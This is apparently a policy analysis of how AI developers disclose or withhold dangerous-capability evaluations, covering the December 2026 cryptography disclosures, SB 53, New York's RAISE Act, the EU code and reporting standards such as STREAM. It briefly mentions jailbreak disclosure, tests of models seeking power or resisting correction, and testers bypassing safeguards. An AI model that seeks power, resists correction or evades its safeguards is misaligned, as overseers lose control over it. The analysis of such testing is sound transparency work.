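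In *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, Cook (2026) reported a rumour, circulating by 5 December, that a new method cut the security of an elliptic-curve key from half its length in bits to a third. A 256-bit key would then provide about 85 bits of security instead of 128. Each bit doubles an attacker's work, so the attack would take trillions of times less effort, though Cook estimated that it might still cost around $100 million. Neither the companies nor the government had confirmed any of this. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, blamed the missing detail for an "information vacuum" that people filled with increasingly dire speculation.

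If Valsorda is right, this was a real mosaic, and the advice on what to replace revealed the most. The NSA could hardly have left that advice out, since a warning is of little use to people who do not know which systems to fix first. Withholding the algorithms' names may therefore have protected very little, while leaving people to worry about RSA as well. Withholding the method is easier to defend. An attacker who knew that P-256 was weak would know where to look, but would still need expertise or a very capable model to find the attack.

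Markets reacted to the incomplete information. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity stocks soared while investors tried to understand the warnings. Bitcoin uses elliptic curves to prove that an owner has authorised a payment, and the joint statement did not say whether these curves were affected. According to The Rupture Brief, Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 around the time of the statement, then fell back by mid-afternoon.

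### What governments said

The most useful outside confirmation came from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who told journalists on 3 December that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse said the discovery concerned algorithms currently in use, but would not name them or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to use it. The British agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, so its confirmation was not wholly independent. The agency also kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the most important systems, years after the date the two companies set for themselves. Anyone judging the danger by how organisations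 behaved would have found mixed evidence.

Governments said less about their own dealings with the companies. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both developers to pause their cryptography research and to confine any later work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies would at first confirm or deny this, according to Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

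Under the rules for Glomar responses, the NSA's notice would probably count as an official admission that the discoveries exist. That admission would not cover the algorithms involved, because the notice named none and neither Valsorda's deductions nor Schneier's source is official. If someone requested records on "weaknesses in P-256", the agency could still try refusing to confirm or deny that it had any.

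### The lattice results Anthropic published

Anthropic had handled another discovery differently only days earlier. On 30 November it published papers describing an attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. The attack would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. Outside cryptographers could read and judge the work, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* that they soon called it theoretical. Valsorda even found it reassuring, because it suggested that the labs had attacked the new standards and found nothing worse.

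The company had done the same in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher, and said that neither attack affected any system in use. Anthropic seems to publish attacks on schemes that nobody yet depends on and to withhold attacks on schemes that many people depend on. This rule is sensible, and outsiders can partly check whether Anthropic follows it by looking at what the company releases.

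But the NSA's warning gave no details, so it was unclear whether the agency meant the lattice papers. Whitehouse had to explain that the new discovery was "not in the same ballpark", and the companies' statement later said the two discoveries were unrelated. A label and one sentence in the original warning would have prevented the confusion without revealing anything about the attack.

### Project Zero's early notices

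Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, routinely announces the existence of flaws it finds. It normally gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Under a trial that began in July 2025, described in Tim Willis's *Policy and Disclosure: 2025 Edition* (2025), it also publishes a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw to the vendor. The notice names the vendor and the product and gives the date of the report and the date the 90 days end, but contains no technical details.

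The notice is mainly for companies that build the vendor's code into their own products. A chip maker may fix its software months before phone makers pass the fix on to their customers. Phone makers that know a fix is coming can ask for it and prepare.

One objection is that attackers learn from the notice which product to examine. Willis answered that it includes nothing that would materially help someone find the flaw. This is convincing for a product as large as Windows, but less so for a small program that an attacker could search completely, and AI tools are making such searches easier. Another objection is that the notice creates pressure without giving users anything to do. Willis accepted that it might bring unwelcome attention to vendors with no other companies downstream of them. Later in 2025, the volunteers behind FFmpeg, a widely used video library, complained that Google was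 reporting AI-discovered flaws to them with a public deadline but no fix.

Project Zero names the product and sets a date for publishing the details, but Anthropic and OpenAI did neither. They had some excuse, because replacing encryption takes years and a 90-day limit would have been reckless. Still, they could have promised to review the secrecy on a fixed date, for example in 2027, when their own systems have moved to new encryption.

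### When a developer may hide that a test exists

The legal cases and the December disclosure together suggest that a developer may hide an evaluation's existence if three conditions hold: knowing only that it ran would help an attacker in a way that public information does not already, a vaguer description would not solve the problem, and nobody outside the developer needs to know about it to protect themselves.

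Most evaluations fail the first condition, because developers' safety policies already name the risks they test for. A test built around one obscure laboratory technique might meet that condition if the entry named the technique, but the entry would then fail the second, because the developer could call it "a test of biological misuse" instead. The December weaknesses failed the third condition because so many organisations had to act. Single details such as a date or a partner's name can also leak information, but that is a problem for the design of the entry.

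In a few cases, even admitting that an evaluation exists could cause harm. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can exploit an unpatched flaw in the control software of one electricity company. Even a vague entry might alert attackers if the company is known to be the developer's only partner in that industry. The electricity company needs to know, but the developer can tell it privately. Secrecy would be justified until the company has fixed the flaw.

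A developer that hides tests should also copy two features of the Glomar response. It should explain publicly what kinds of tests it may leave off its list, as the court required of the CIA, so that readers know the list may have gaps. And it should give the same answer about those subjects whether or not it has run a test. The drawback is that the developer can no longer reassure the public that it has tested for a danger in those areas and found none.

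### Delays, counts and private notice

A developer with a good reason to hide a test today can still disclose it later. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) proposes such a system for jailbreaks, ways of getting around a model's safeguards. An independent organisation would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, under an embargo long enough to fix the flaw, after which the finder could publish. Current practice is often much stricter. Anthropic's reward programme for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction bars participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without its consent. An embargo on a withheld evaluation should end on a fixed date unless someone outside the project team agrees to extend it, and the late entry should include the test's date so that readers can see how long they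 waited.

In the meantime, the developer can publish totals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want regular figures on how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how severe they are and how long fixes take. Small totals can still reveal a secret. If a developer reports no unlisted evaluations for two years and then one in the month it delays a new model, readers will connect the two. The USA FREEDOM Act (2015) addresses a similar problem by letting companies report the number of secret national-security demands for customer data in broad bands, such as 0 to 999. An AI developer could report "0 to 4 unlisted evaluations" once a year. Because the band starts at zero, readers would not learn whether there were any, only that there were no more than four.

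Private notice to an authority can come first, since it does not have to wait for a fix or an annual report. The two companies reported their cryptographic findings to the US government promptly, which made a coordinated warning possible. Reporting privately also made the government a partner in deciding "what to disclose and when". The reported request to pause research shows how private notice can lead to instructions that the public cannot examine. A report also does not guarantee a response. When Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, an AI developer, about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, the only reply was automated. A useful notice would therefore go to a named official who has to acknowledge it, and would include the date the public entry is due.

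## What AI laws and company reports now say about withheld evaluations

Since January 2026, California has required AI developers to explain what they cut from the safety documents they must publish. The rule resembles a short Vaughn index, and New York has copied it into a law that takes effect in January 2027. A European Union code gives regulators more information than the public gets, and six US companies have promised the White House they will submit to audits. But neither California nor New York makes developers list their tests, so the company that ran a withheld evaluation still mostly determines what readers learn about it.

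### California's redaction clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they test for and manage catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

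When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card with the same information is enough.

Section 22757.12(f) lets a developer redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must then "describe the character and justification of the redaction", as far as the reasons for redacting allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Readers should therefore learn that something is missing, roughly what it is and why.

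The table compares the clause with what US courts expect from a federal agency.

| What courts expect of an agency | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| A list of every withheld record | No list, only an explanation of redactions in published documents |
| A description of each record | The "character" of the redaction |
| The exemption the agency relies on | A "justification", based on one of the permitted grounds |
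| A reason tied to each passage | Unclear, since the law does not say whether one explanation can cover many redactions |
| The harm that release would cause | No separate statement, though the redaction must be "necessary" |
| Release of the parts that are safe | No express duty, though "necessary" implies one |
| A defence of the claim in court if a requester sues | A defence only if the state's Attorney General sues |

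SB 53 does not define "character" or "justification". A developer might write, "We removed two paragraphs on how we prompted the model, because they would help an attacker get the same answers." Or it might write only, "Redacted for public safety and to protect trade secrets." The second version is as uninformative as the FBI codes that Judge Browning rejected in the Lennon case, but the law's wording does not clearly rule it out.

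Limiting the explanation to what the reasons for withholding permit is sensible in principle, and courts give agencies the same latitude. But SB 53 applies this limit to trade secrets as well as public safety, so a company could cite a commercial worry to justify a thin explanation. Read as broadly as possible, the limit might even allow a developer to remove a passage without saying so. That would amount to a Glomar response, but without a judge to review whether it was justified.

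The five-year retention rule is the clause's most useful addition. If a redaction is later found to have hidden an alarming result, the original text should still exist, and the Attorney General can compare it with the company's explanation. But the rule covers only information that the developer redacted, not tests that were never included in the document.

### How a test can disappear without a redaction

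Suppose a developer runs ten biological tests on a new model. Nine are reassuring, but in the tenth the model helps novices through a difficult laboratory step. The company publishes only this summary, "We assessed biological risk with a range of tests and concluded that the model remains below our threshold." The company left the tenth test out when it wrote the summary, so it has not redacted anything. The redaction clause therefore doesn't require it to explain the omission or retain the omitted information.

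Whether this breaks the law depends on what counts as an "assessment", which SB 53 also leaves undefined. If each of the ten tests is an assessment, the company has to summarise all ten. If the ten together are one assessment of biological risk, a single sentence might be enough. The second reading fits the rest of the law better. In the part about frameworks, an assessment is the step where the developer decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and companies usually base that decision on many tests. A developer that left out biology altogether would have a much weaker defence.

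A developer can leave out a test in two other ways. First, the duty covers only assessments conducted under the developer's own framework, so an exploratory study outside the framework may not need a summary. The developer writes the framework and can change it, although it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. Second, the report is due only when the developer releases a new or substantially modified model. If researchers discover a dangerous ability a month later, the law doesn't require the developer to update the report.

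In defence of the law, a summary has to leave things out. A developer may run the same automated benchmark on dozens of versions of a model during training, and few readers would want an account of every run. The developer could group similar tests, as a court would let an agency do with similar records, but the need for brevity doesn't justify dropping a type of test from the report, least of all one whose result differed from the others.

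### The ban on misleading statements

A separate part of SB 53 provides the main legal protection against this kind of omission. It bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks.

In the example of the ten tests, the company would probably break this rule if it wrote that none of its tests had shown a dangerous ability. The sentence it published is harder to challenge, because the company did conclude that the model was below the threshold and never claimed to have described every test. A court might still find the sentence misleading, because most readers would expect a company to mention a result as worrying as the tenth test's.

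The company would then have a further defence, because the ban does not cover a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances. It could say that its scientists thought the tenth test was badly designed, which may well be true, since tests of AI models are often unreliable. To judge whether this explanation was reasonable, the Attorney General would need to find out that the test existed and then examine it.

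A large developer that breaks the rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in this group. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies to developers with lower revenue, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of Senator Scott Wiener's bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the concessions the bill's sponsors made to meet objections. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception, and dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030.

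Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. It expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. This criticism is strong for withheld evaluations because a journalist who sees a redaction can ask about it, but nothing in the report would reveal a test that the company never mentioned.

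That leaves employees as the most likely source of information about withheld evaluations. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents if they tell the Attorney General that they have reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the sponsors removed contractors from this protection. Developers hire outside contractors to run some of their most sensitive tests, so the law may not protect the person who knows about a withheld test.

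### Tests on models used only inside the company

A developer may use a new model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets.

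The public cannot see the internal-use summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office must limit access to staff who need the information. The Office must also write a yearly report on safety incidents, but the law does not require it to include even the number of summaries it received.

An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. In the final law, the California Legislature explained that it kept them secret because they may contain information that could threaten public safety. This is a good reason to withhold some passages but a poor reason to withhold every summary in full, including one that reports no significant risk. The D.C. Circuit rejected a similar approach to classified documents in the Scientology case.

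Public reports can leave out a great deal. The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026, for example, came from tests of unreleased models, for which no transparency report was yet due.

### New York's amended law

New York came close to adopting a stronger law. Its governor signed the first version in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in its final text, closely follows SB 53. It has the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, the same requirement for public summaries, and the same ban on misleading statements, with the same good-faith exception. Its redaction clause is nearly identical to California's, including the duty to describe "character and justification" and the five-year retention period.

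The version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) signed in December differed in several ways that matter for withheld evaluations.

| Subject | First version | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining redactions to the public | No duty | The developer must describe their character and justification |
| State access | Officials could demand the safety protocol, with only the redactions that federal law required | No equivalent right |
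| Test records | Detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the test, kept while the model was in use and for five years after | Only redacted information, kept for five years |
| Misleading omissions | Banned if the developer acted knowingly | The ban mentions only statements |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

The amendment therefore gave the public an explanation of redactions that the first version lacked, but took a good deal away from the state. The loss of access is slightly less serious than it looks, because the right covered the safety protocol, which would have described the testing procedure in detail, but did not expressly cover the results. Officials could still have learned which tests a company planned to run and then asked what happened with those tests.

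The rule on test records would probably have done more. In the ten-test example, the developer would have had to keep a full record of the tenth test if it had used it in an assessment required by the law or the developer's own protocol. The words "or omissions" would also have made it easier to argue that leaving the test out was illegal. Under the amended law, the state must show that something the company did say was misleading.

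New York's final law has one advantage over California's: it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. The office may consider additional "reporting or publication requirements", and could, for example, require developers to list each assessment behind a published summary. It must also agree before a developer departs from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries. These summaries are confidential, as in California, but the office's annual report, due from 2028, may include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, which could include the number of summaries.

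The law firm Davis Polk (2026) points out that New York, like California, provides no penalty for a smaller frontier developer that makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, the code clearly distinguishes between what regulators see and what the public sees.

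By the time a company releases such a model in Europe, it gives a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. The report covers how the company assessed the model's risks and what it did about them. The company may redact this copy only where national security law requires. The public version summarizes the results and the safeguards. Companies publish it only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The code doesn't require them to describe or justify what they removed.

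Readers in California get an explanation of each redaction, but no state official routinely sees the redacted text. In Europe, the AI Office sees nearly everything, but readers may not know that the published summary has gaps. The European approach has an obvious advantage for dangerous biological tests, because someone outside the company can compare the summary with the full report. However, the public must trust the AI Office to notice a slanted summary and act on it.

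### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary commitments. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia as participants, and describes internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that the standards include protections against models gaining unintended access to computer systems, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also stressed that the accord is voluntary.

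As reported, these commitments provide for checks on companies but don't require the findings to be made public. An auditor could examine a withheld evaluation and report only to the company's board, so that no one else would know the test took place. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The terms could still become more demanding. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, and in December it gave the companies until the end of the year to hire outside auditors, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

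The administration's framework for reviewing new models was still private when the companies signed. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' fears that this secrecy could let the government quietly decide which companies get a head start. On 9 September, a group of advocates asked Trump to release the framework. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), praised the administration's aims but said the framework "must be public".

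### Whether federal law could override the states

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a federal agency tested a model under a contract that required secrecy, the developer could use the second exception to argue that it need not mention the test in its Californian report.

The threat of federal pre-emption predates the signing of New York's law. According to Davis Polk, Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that raised the possibility of lawsuits against states with "the most onerous and excessive" AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a court or Congress would have to act. A client alert from the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), described New York's law as in tension with the administration's wish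 for a single federal standard.

The White House has proposed a national standard that would pre-empt state AI laws without creating new regulators, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. It was still a proposal in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, contains a section on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. If Congress overrode state laws without replacing them, developers would lose their only clear legal duty in the United States to explain redactions. A federal law could instead add independent verification, which SB 53 lacks.

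### Meta's report on Code World Model

Some companies already describe their withheld tests in more detail than SB 53 requires. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a fairly small, publicly downloadable model for writing and reasoning about code. The model is probably too small to count as a frontier model under California law.

Meta sorted its biological and chemical tests into three groups: public tests, private tests of abilities with both good and bad uses, and private "high risk" tests. The high-risk tests cover work directly related to harmful biological agents or to deliberately chosen stand-ins for them. Meta named three of these tests and published their scores, but not their questions.

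For one test, the BioProtocol Proxy, experts chose 15 low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones and wrote 60 full laboratory protocols for them. Meta turned these into 400 multiple-choice questions. Its Code World Model got 43.6% right, while the three other open models Meta tested scored 46.0% to 51.0%. A second test, the BioKnowledge Proxy, had 200 questions with one correct answer and 100 with several. The model scored 69.5% on the single-answer questions and 28.7% on the others, again the lowest of the four. On the third, the Human Pathogens Capabilities Test, it scored 31.2%, almost exactly the same as human experts. Meta gave similar details for a private hacking test, in which the model solved one of 12 challenges.

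From these results, Meta concluded that releasing the model was unlikely to add to the danger from models that people could already download. It rated the risk "moderate" under its own framework. This is a nearly complete account of a withheld evaluation. Readers know who helped design the tests, how large they were, what Meta compared the model with and how the results affected the release. The report labels the tests high-risk, so readers can easily guess why the questions are private.

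Meta disclosed enough for readers to also criticise its reasoning without seeing the test questions. The comparison shows that the model is no worse than its rivals, but not that any of them is safe. Meta also said that it did not retrain the model to remove its safeguards or strengthen harmful abilities, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in language models. This is a significant weakness in the evaluation of a model that anyone can download and modify, and Meta acknowledged that it should explore testing retrained versions in future.

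Meta disclosed much less about another set of tests in the same report. These tests checked whether the model resists human correction and whether it seeks power, so they measured how it tends to behave rather than what it can do. Meta wrote that the results "did not reveal any concerning findings" but gave no scores because the research was "still too nascent for meaningful interpretation". It also did not describe how the tests worked.

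Meta's explanation may be honest, since researchers have trouble building realistic tests of this kind. But it is odd to call results too immature to interpret and also report that they are not concerning. SB 53 does not list immaturity as a ground for redaction. A developer covered by the law could still leave such results out of a summary, and it would not have to explain the omission even as briefly as Meta did, because it would not have redacted anything.

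### How other developers compare

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, contains a clearer example of a developer withholding a whole set of results. Anthropic wrote that it does not publish the results of its nuclear-risk tests with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, and that the agency gives even Anthropic only high-level measures and guidance, to protect sensitive nuclear information. The card discloses that the tests exist and help shape safeguards, who runs them, and why the results are secret, but not how many tests there were or whether this model did better or worse than the last one.

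The table sets these examples beside Meta's one-sentence account of its tests on Llama 3.1.

| Tests | Existence | Character | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons tests on Llama 3.1 (Meta, 2024) | Disclosed | Almost nothing beyond the subject | Withheld, apart from a one-line conclusion |
| Private biology tests on Code World Model (Meta, 2026) | Disclosed, with names | Design, size, comparison models and bearing on the release; the reason for secrecy is only implied | Scores disclosed, questions withheld |
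| Tests of power-seeking and resistance to correction on Code World Model (Meta, 2026) | Disclosed | Subject and reason for withholding | Withheld, apart from a one-line conclusion |
| Nuclear tests on Claude models (Anthropic, 2025) | Disclosed | Tester, purpose and reason for secrecy | Withheld, including the results |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Seven companies prepared their own reports for the Index, and the researchers gathered information about the other six. Two researchers scored each company independently, agreed on 89.4% of the scores and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then contest the results.

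Five of the questions concern risk. The next table gives the results for six of the companies.

| Company and model | Reported risk tests when it released the model | Named its outside risk evaluators | Published the code and prompts for its risk tests | Points for risk, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
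| Google, Gemini 2.5 | No | No | No | 1 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | No | No | No | 1 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | No | No | No | 0 |

Only four of the 13 companies tested for risks before release and reported the results at the same time, while twelve did so for their models' general abilities. Wan and colleagues suggest that this is because a good score on an ability test helps sell a model, whereas a published risk could help someone sue the company. If they are right, developers will tend to leave out the tests that the public most needs to know about, and a law that requires only summaries will do little to stop them.

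The average score across all 100 questions fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of this fall is probably because the researchers made the test harder, adding 55 new questions and making others stricter, and because only half as many companies submitted reports as the year before. But some companies did stop publishing information they had previously released. The Index covers models from before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show whether the law has made developers more open.

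Companies that signed the EU code scored slightly higher on the Index than those that did not, but they gained those points mostly on matters such as usage policies. The code is unlikely to explain the difference, because the researchers chose the models for the Index in May 2025, before the code was published. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

Another limitation of the Index is that it awards the point for a reproducible risk test only to companies that publish the code and prompts. A developer that withholds a dangerous set of questions for good reason therefore loses the same point as one that did not bother to publish a harmless set. IBM may have found it easier to publish everything because its tests contained little hazardous material.

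If a contract prevents a company from disclosing something, the researchers generally still award the point as long as the company is clear about the contract. They could similarly give partial credit to a developer that names a hazardous test, describes it and explains what it has withheld. Meta's account of its private biology tests would then do well, but its sentence about Llama 3.1 would still earn almost nothing.

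## What a public entry for a withheld evaluation can safely contain

California and New York require developers to describe the "character" of what they redact, but neither law explains what such a description should cover. Developers could fill this gap by using the same headings in every entry (the public description of one withheld evaluation). Researchers have already worked out most of these headings for openly reported tests. Writing the text under each heading is harder, because it must let readers judge the test while revealing little to an attacker.

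### What STREAM asks developers to report

STREAM, a standard by McCaslin and colleagues for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities, grew out of a checklist that one of its authors had written for analysing company reports. The three lead authors each built on the checklist separately, merged their drafts, and revised the result after comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They also had five people score two recent reports with a late draft to test whether different readers would reach the same verdict, and then clarified the wording.

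The published version has 28 criteria in six groups:

- Three link the test to a threat, for example by asking what score would count as evidence of danger.
- Nine deal with how the developer built and graded the test.
- Three deal with how hard the testers tried to get the best out of the model.
- Three deal with the model's scores.
- Five deal with the human comparison group, or the reason for not having one.
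- Five deal with what the developer concluded, including any disagreements among its staff.

STREAM gives a report one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. A report on a badly designed test can earn full marks, because STREAM grades only the reporting.

Only a few of the criteria call for material from inside the test, such as a sample question or the prompt for an automatic grader, and they allow both to be redacted. The paper's invented sample asks the model for a laboratory protocol to enhance a trait of a pathogen. The paper blacks out the pathogen, the trait and every step of the answer, but says that the removed text consists of four protocol steps of about 600 words and three containment procedures of about 450. It also says that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty and that its level of detail is typical of the test. A biologist can tell from this that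 the model has to write a long technical plan, which is much harder than picking an answer from a list.

The sample also contains a small leak. The redaction is labelled "pathogen" in the question but "viral pathogen" in the answer. This is harmless here because the example is invented, but in a real one it would let an attacker rule out bacteria.

The sample report also includes a passage for tests that a developer cannot describe in detail. Its invented company writes that it assessed 12 chemical and biological threat scenarios, that information hazards prevent it from reporting them, and that the results did not call for a higher risk rating. Elsewhere, the company explains that it would have raised the rating if at least three of five conditions had held, one of which was a "major" increase in threat in four or more scenarios. It gave this rule to the British and American government testing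 institutes before it began the assessment. Readers therefore know what result would have mattered, even though they never see the scenarios. The company does not disclose whether the safeguards were on or how many scenarios came out badly, though it could probably have disclosed both safely.

### The circumstances of a test

STREAM covers the circumstances of a test, such as who chose and paid the testers, in less detail. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses these, drawing on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. It asks testers to report who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer selected and paid them, and who reviewed their work. It also asks them to justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of their findings.

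The researchers then scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what they tested and 1.15 for explaining how, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which includes payment and conflicts of interest. None stated when its findings would expire. The scores measure only openness, so a report could get full marks for outside review by admitting it had none and explaining why.

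The information that reports most often omit is among the safest to publish. If readers learn from an entry that a contractor had two weeks for the work and could not publish without the developer's consent, experts will know to treat a reassuring result with caution, and attackers will gain almost nothing. Testers with good reasons to stay anonymous can still describe their qualifications as a group. The main drawback is that disclosure takes time, which Staufer and colleagues acknowledge is already short for many evaluators.

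### Twelve fields for an entry

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* ranks what companies might tell outside testers, from yes-or-no statements about internal tests to full transcripts. The entry in this table falls between the two.

| Field | What an honest reader learns | What an attacker could learn | A safer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier and date | Whether the test came before the release, and whether the developer has repeated it | When a new danger or an unannounced model appeared | A neutral number and the quarter |
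| Model version | Whether the developer tested the model people use | Which version is most worth stealing | The public name, plus how the tested version differed |
| Risk domain | Which danger the developer checked | A particular agent, technique or target | The wording of the developer's published safety policy |
| Type of test | How strong the evidence is | Which practical step worries the developer | "Written questions" or "laboratory trial", without the task |
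| Number of items | Whether chance could explain the result | What the developer added since the last test | A range |
| Safeguards | Whether the score reflects ability or refusals | How the testers got past the safeguards | On, off or both, with the refusal rate |
| Comparison group | What the score means | Who has dangerous expertise, and where they work | Size range, qualifications, time and tools |
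| Result band | How close the model is to the danger level | Which model would help most | Above, near or below a threshold |
| Effect on release | Whether the developer acted on the result | Where protection is thin | The general measure, such as "no public download" |
| Reason for withholding | Whether the secrecy fits the material | Which hidden passage is useful | One reason for each type of material |
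| Who has seen the full version | Whether anyone outside could object | Whom to bribe or hack | The organisation, without staff names |
| Review date | When to ask again | When the developer expects to fix a weakness | The quarter or year |

A developer that leaves a field empty should say so and explain why. *Evaluation Cards* lets evaluators fill in only some fields, which is sensible for a project that gathers published results on 5,816 models. But 96.5% of its combinations of model, benchmark and measure lack at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The rule has to be stricter for a withheld test because readers have no other information about it.

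The model's name may not be enough to identify what was tested. The same project found results for one model under "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". A developer may also test an early version that is weaker than the one it releases. McCaslin and colleagues want the report to include whether the two versions are identical and, if not, roughly how their abilities differ. The developer can disclose this without publishing any version's internal name.

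A public entry can give a range for the number of questions without losing much useful information. If a model gets about half of 100 independent questions right, the 95% margin of error from chance alone is roughly 10 percentage points either way. With 200 questions, the margin is about 7 points. Readers can therefore judge a result nearly as well from "100 to 200 questions" as from the exact number. "Fewer than 200" is too vague for this because it could describe a ten-question test, which would have a margin of about 31 points.

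Developers tend to describe safeguards loosely. Bowen and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of earlier Claude models without defining the term, and that models Meta had tested "without guardrails" still refused some requests. If the test counts a refusal as a wrong answer, a model that could do the task but declines will look weak. An entry can address this by giving the share of questions the model refused. It can also state, without revealing the methods, how much effort went into bypassing the safeguards. In STREAM's sample text, a fictional team spent 240 person-hours over six weeks developing attacks.

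Readers need to know about the comparison group to interpret a score. STREAM's invented example is a group of 15 experts with doctorates who had up to eight hours, internet access but no AI, and bonuses for high scores. These details would not help an attacker, but combined with a list of the group's publications they might identify its members. If there was no comparison group, the developer should explain why and offer another comparison, such as a stronger model's score.

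A result band depends on a threshold, which the developer should fix before the test. The entry should report the best run as well as the average, because a single dangerous answer may be enough for an attacker. In one of STREAM's invented results, a model averages 47.3% but reaches 68.8% in its best run. If the danger threshold were 60%, "below the threshold" would describe the average but not the best run. The same model scores 63.7% when the testers give it better supporting software, more time and five attempts. An entry should therefore give bands for both the average and the best run under the strongest conditions the testers tried.

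To describe how a withheld test affected the release decision, a developer has to say how much it counted compared with the other tests. The sample report in STREAM ranks its evidence as primary, important, supporting or minor, and a developer could safely use the same labels for a withheld test. A test that counted for little needs less explanation than one that decided the release.

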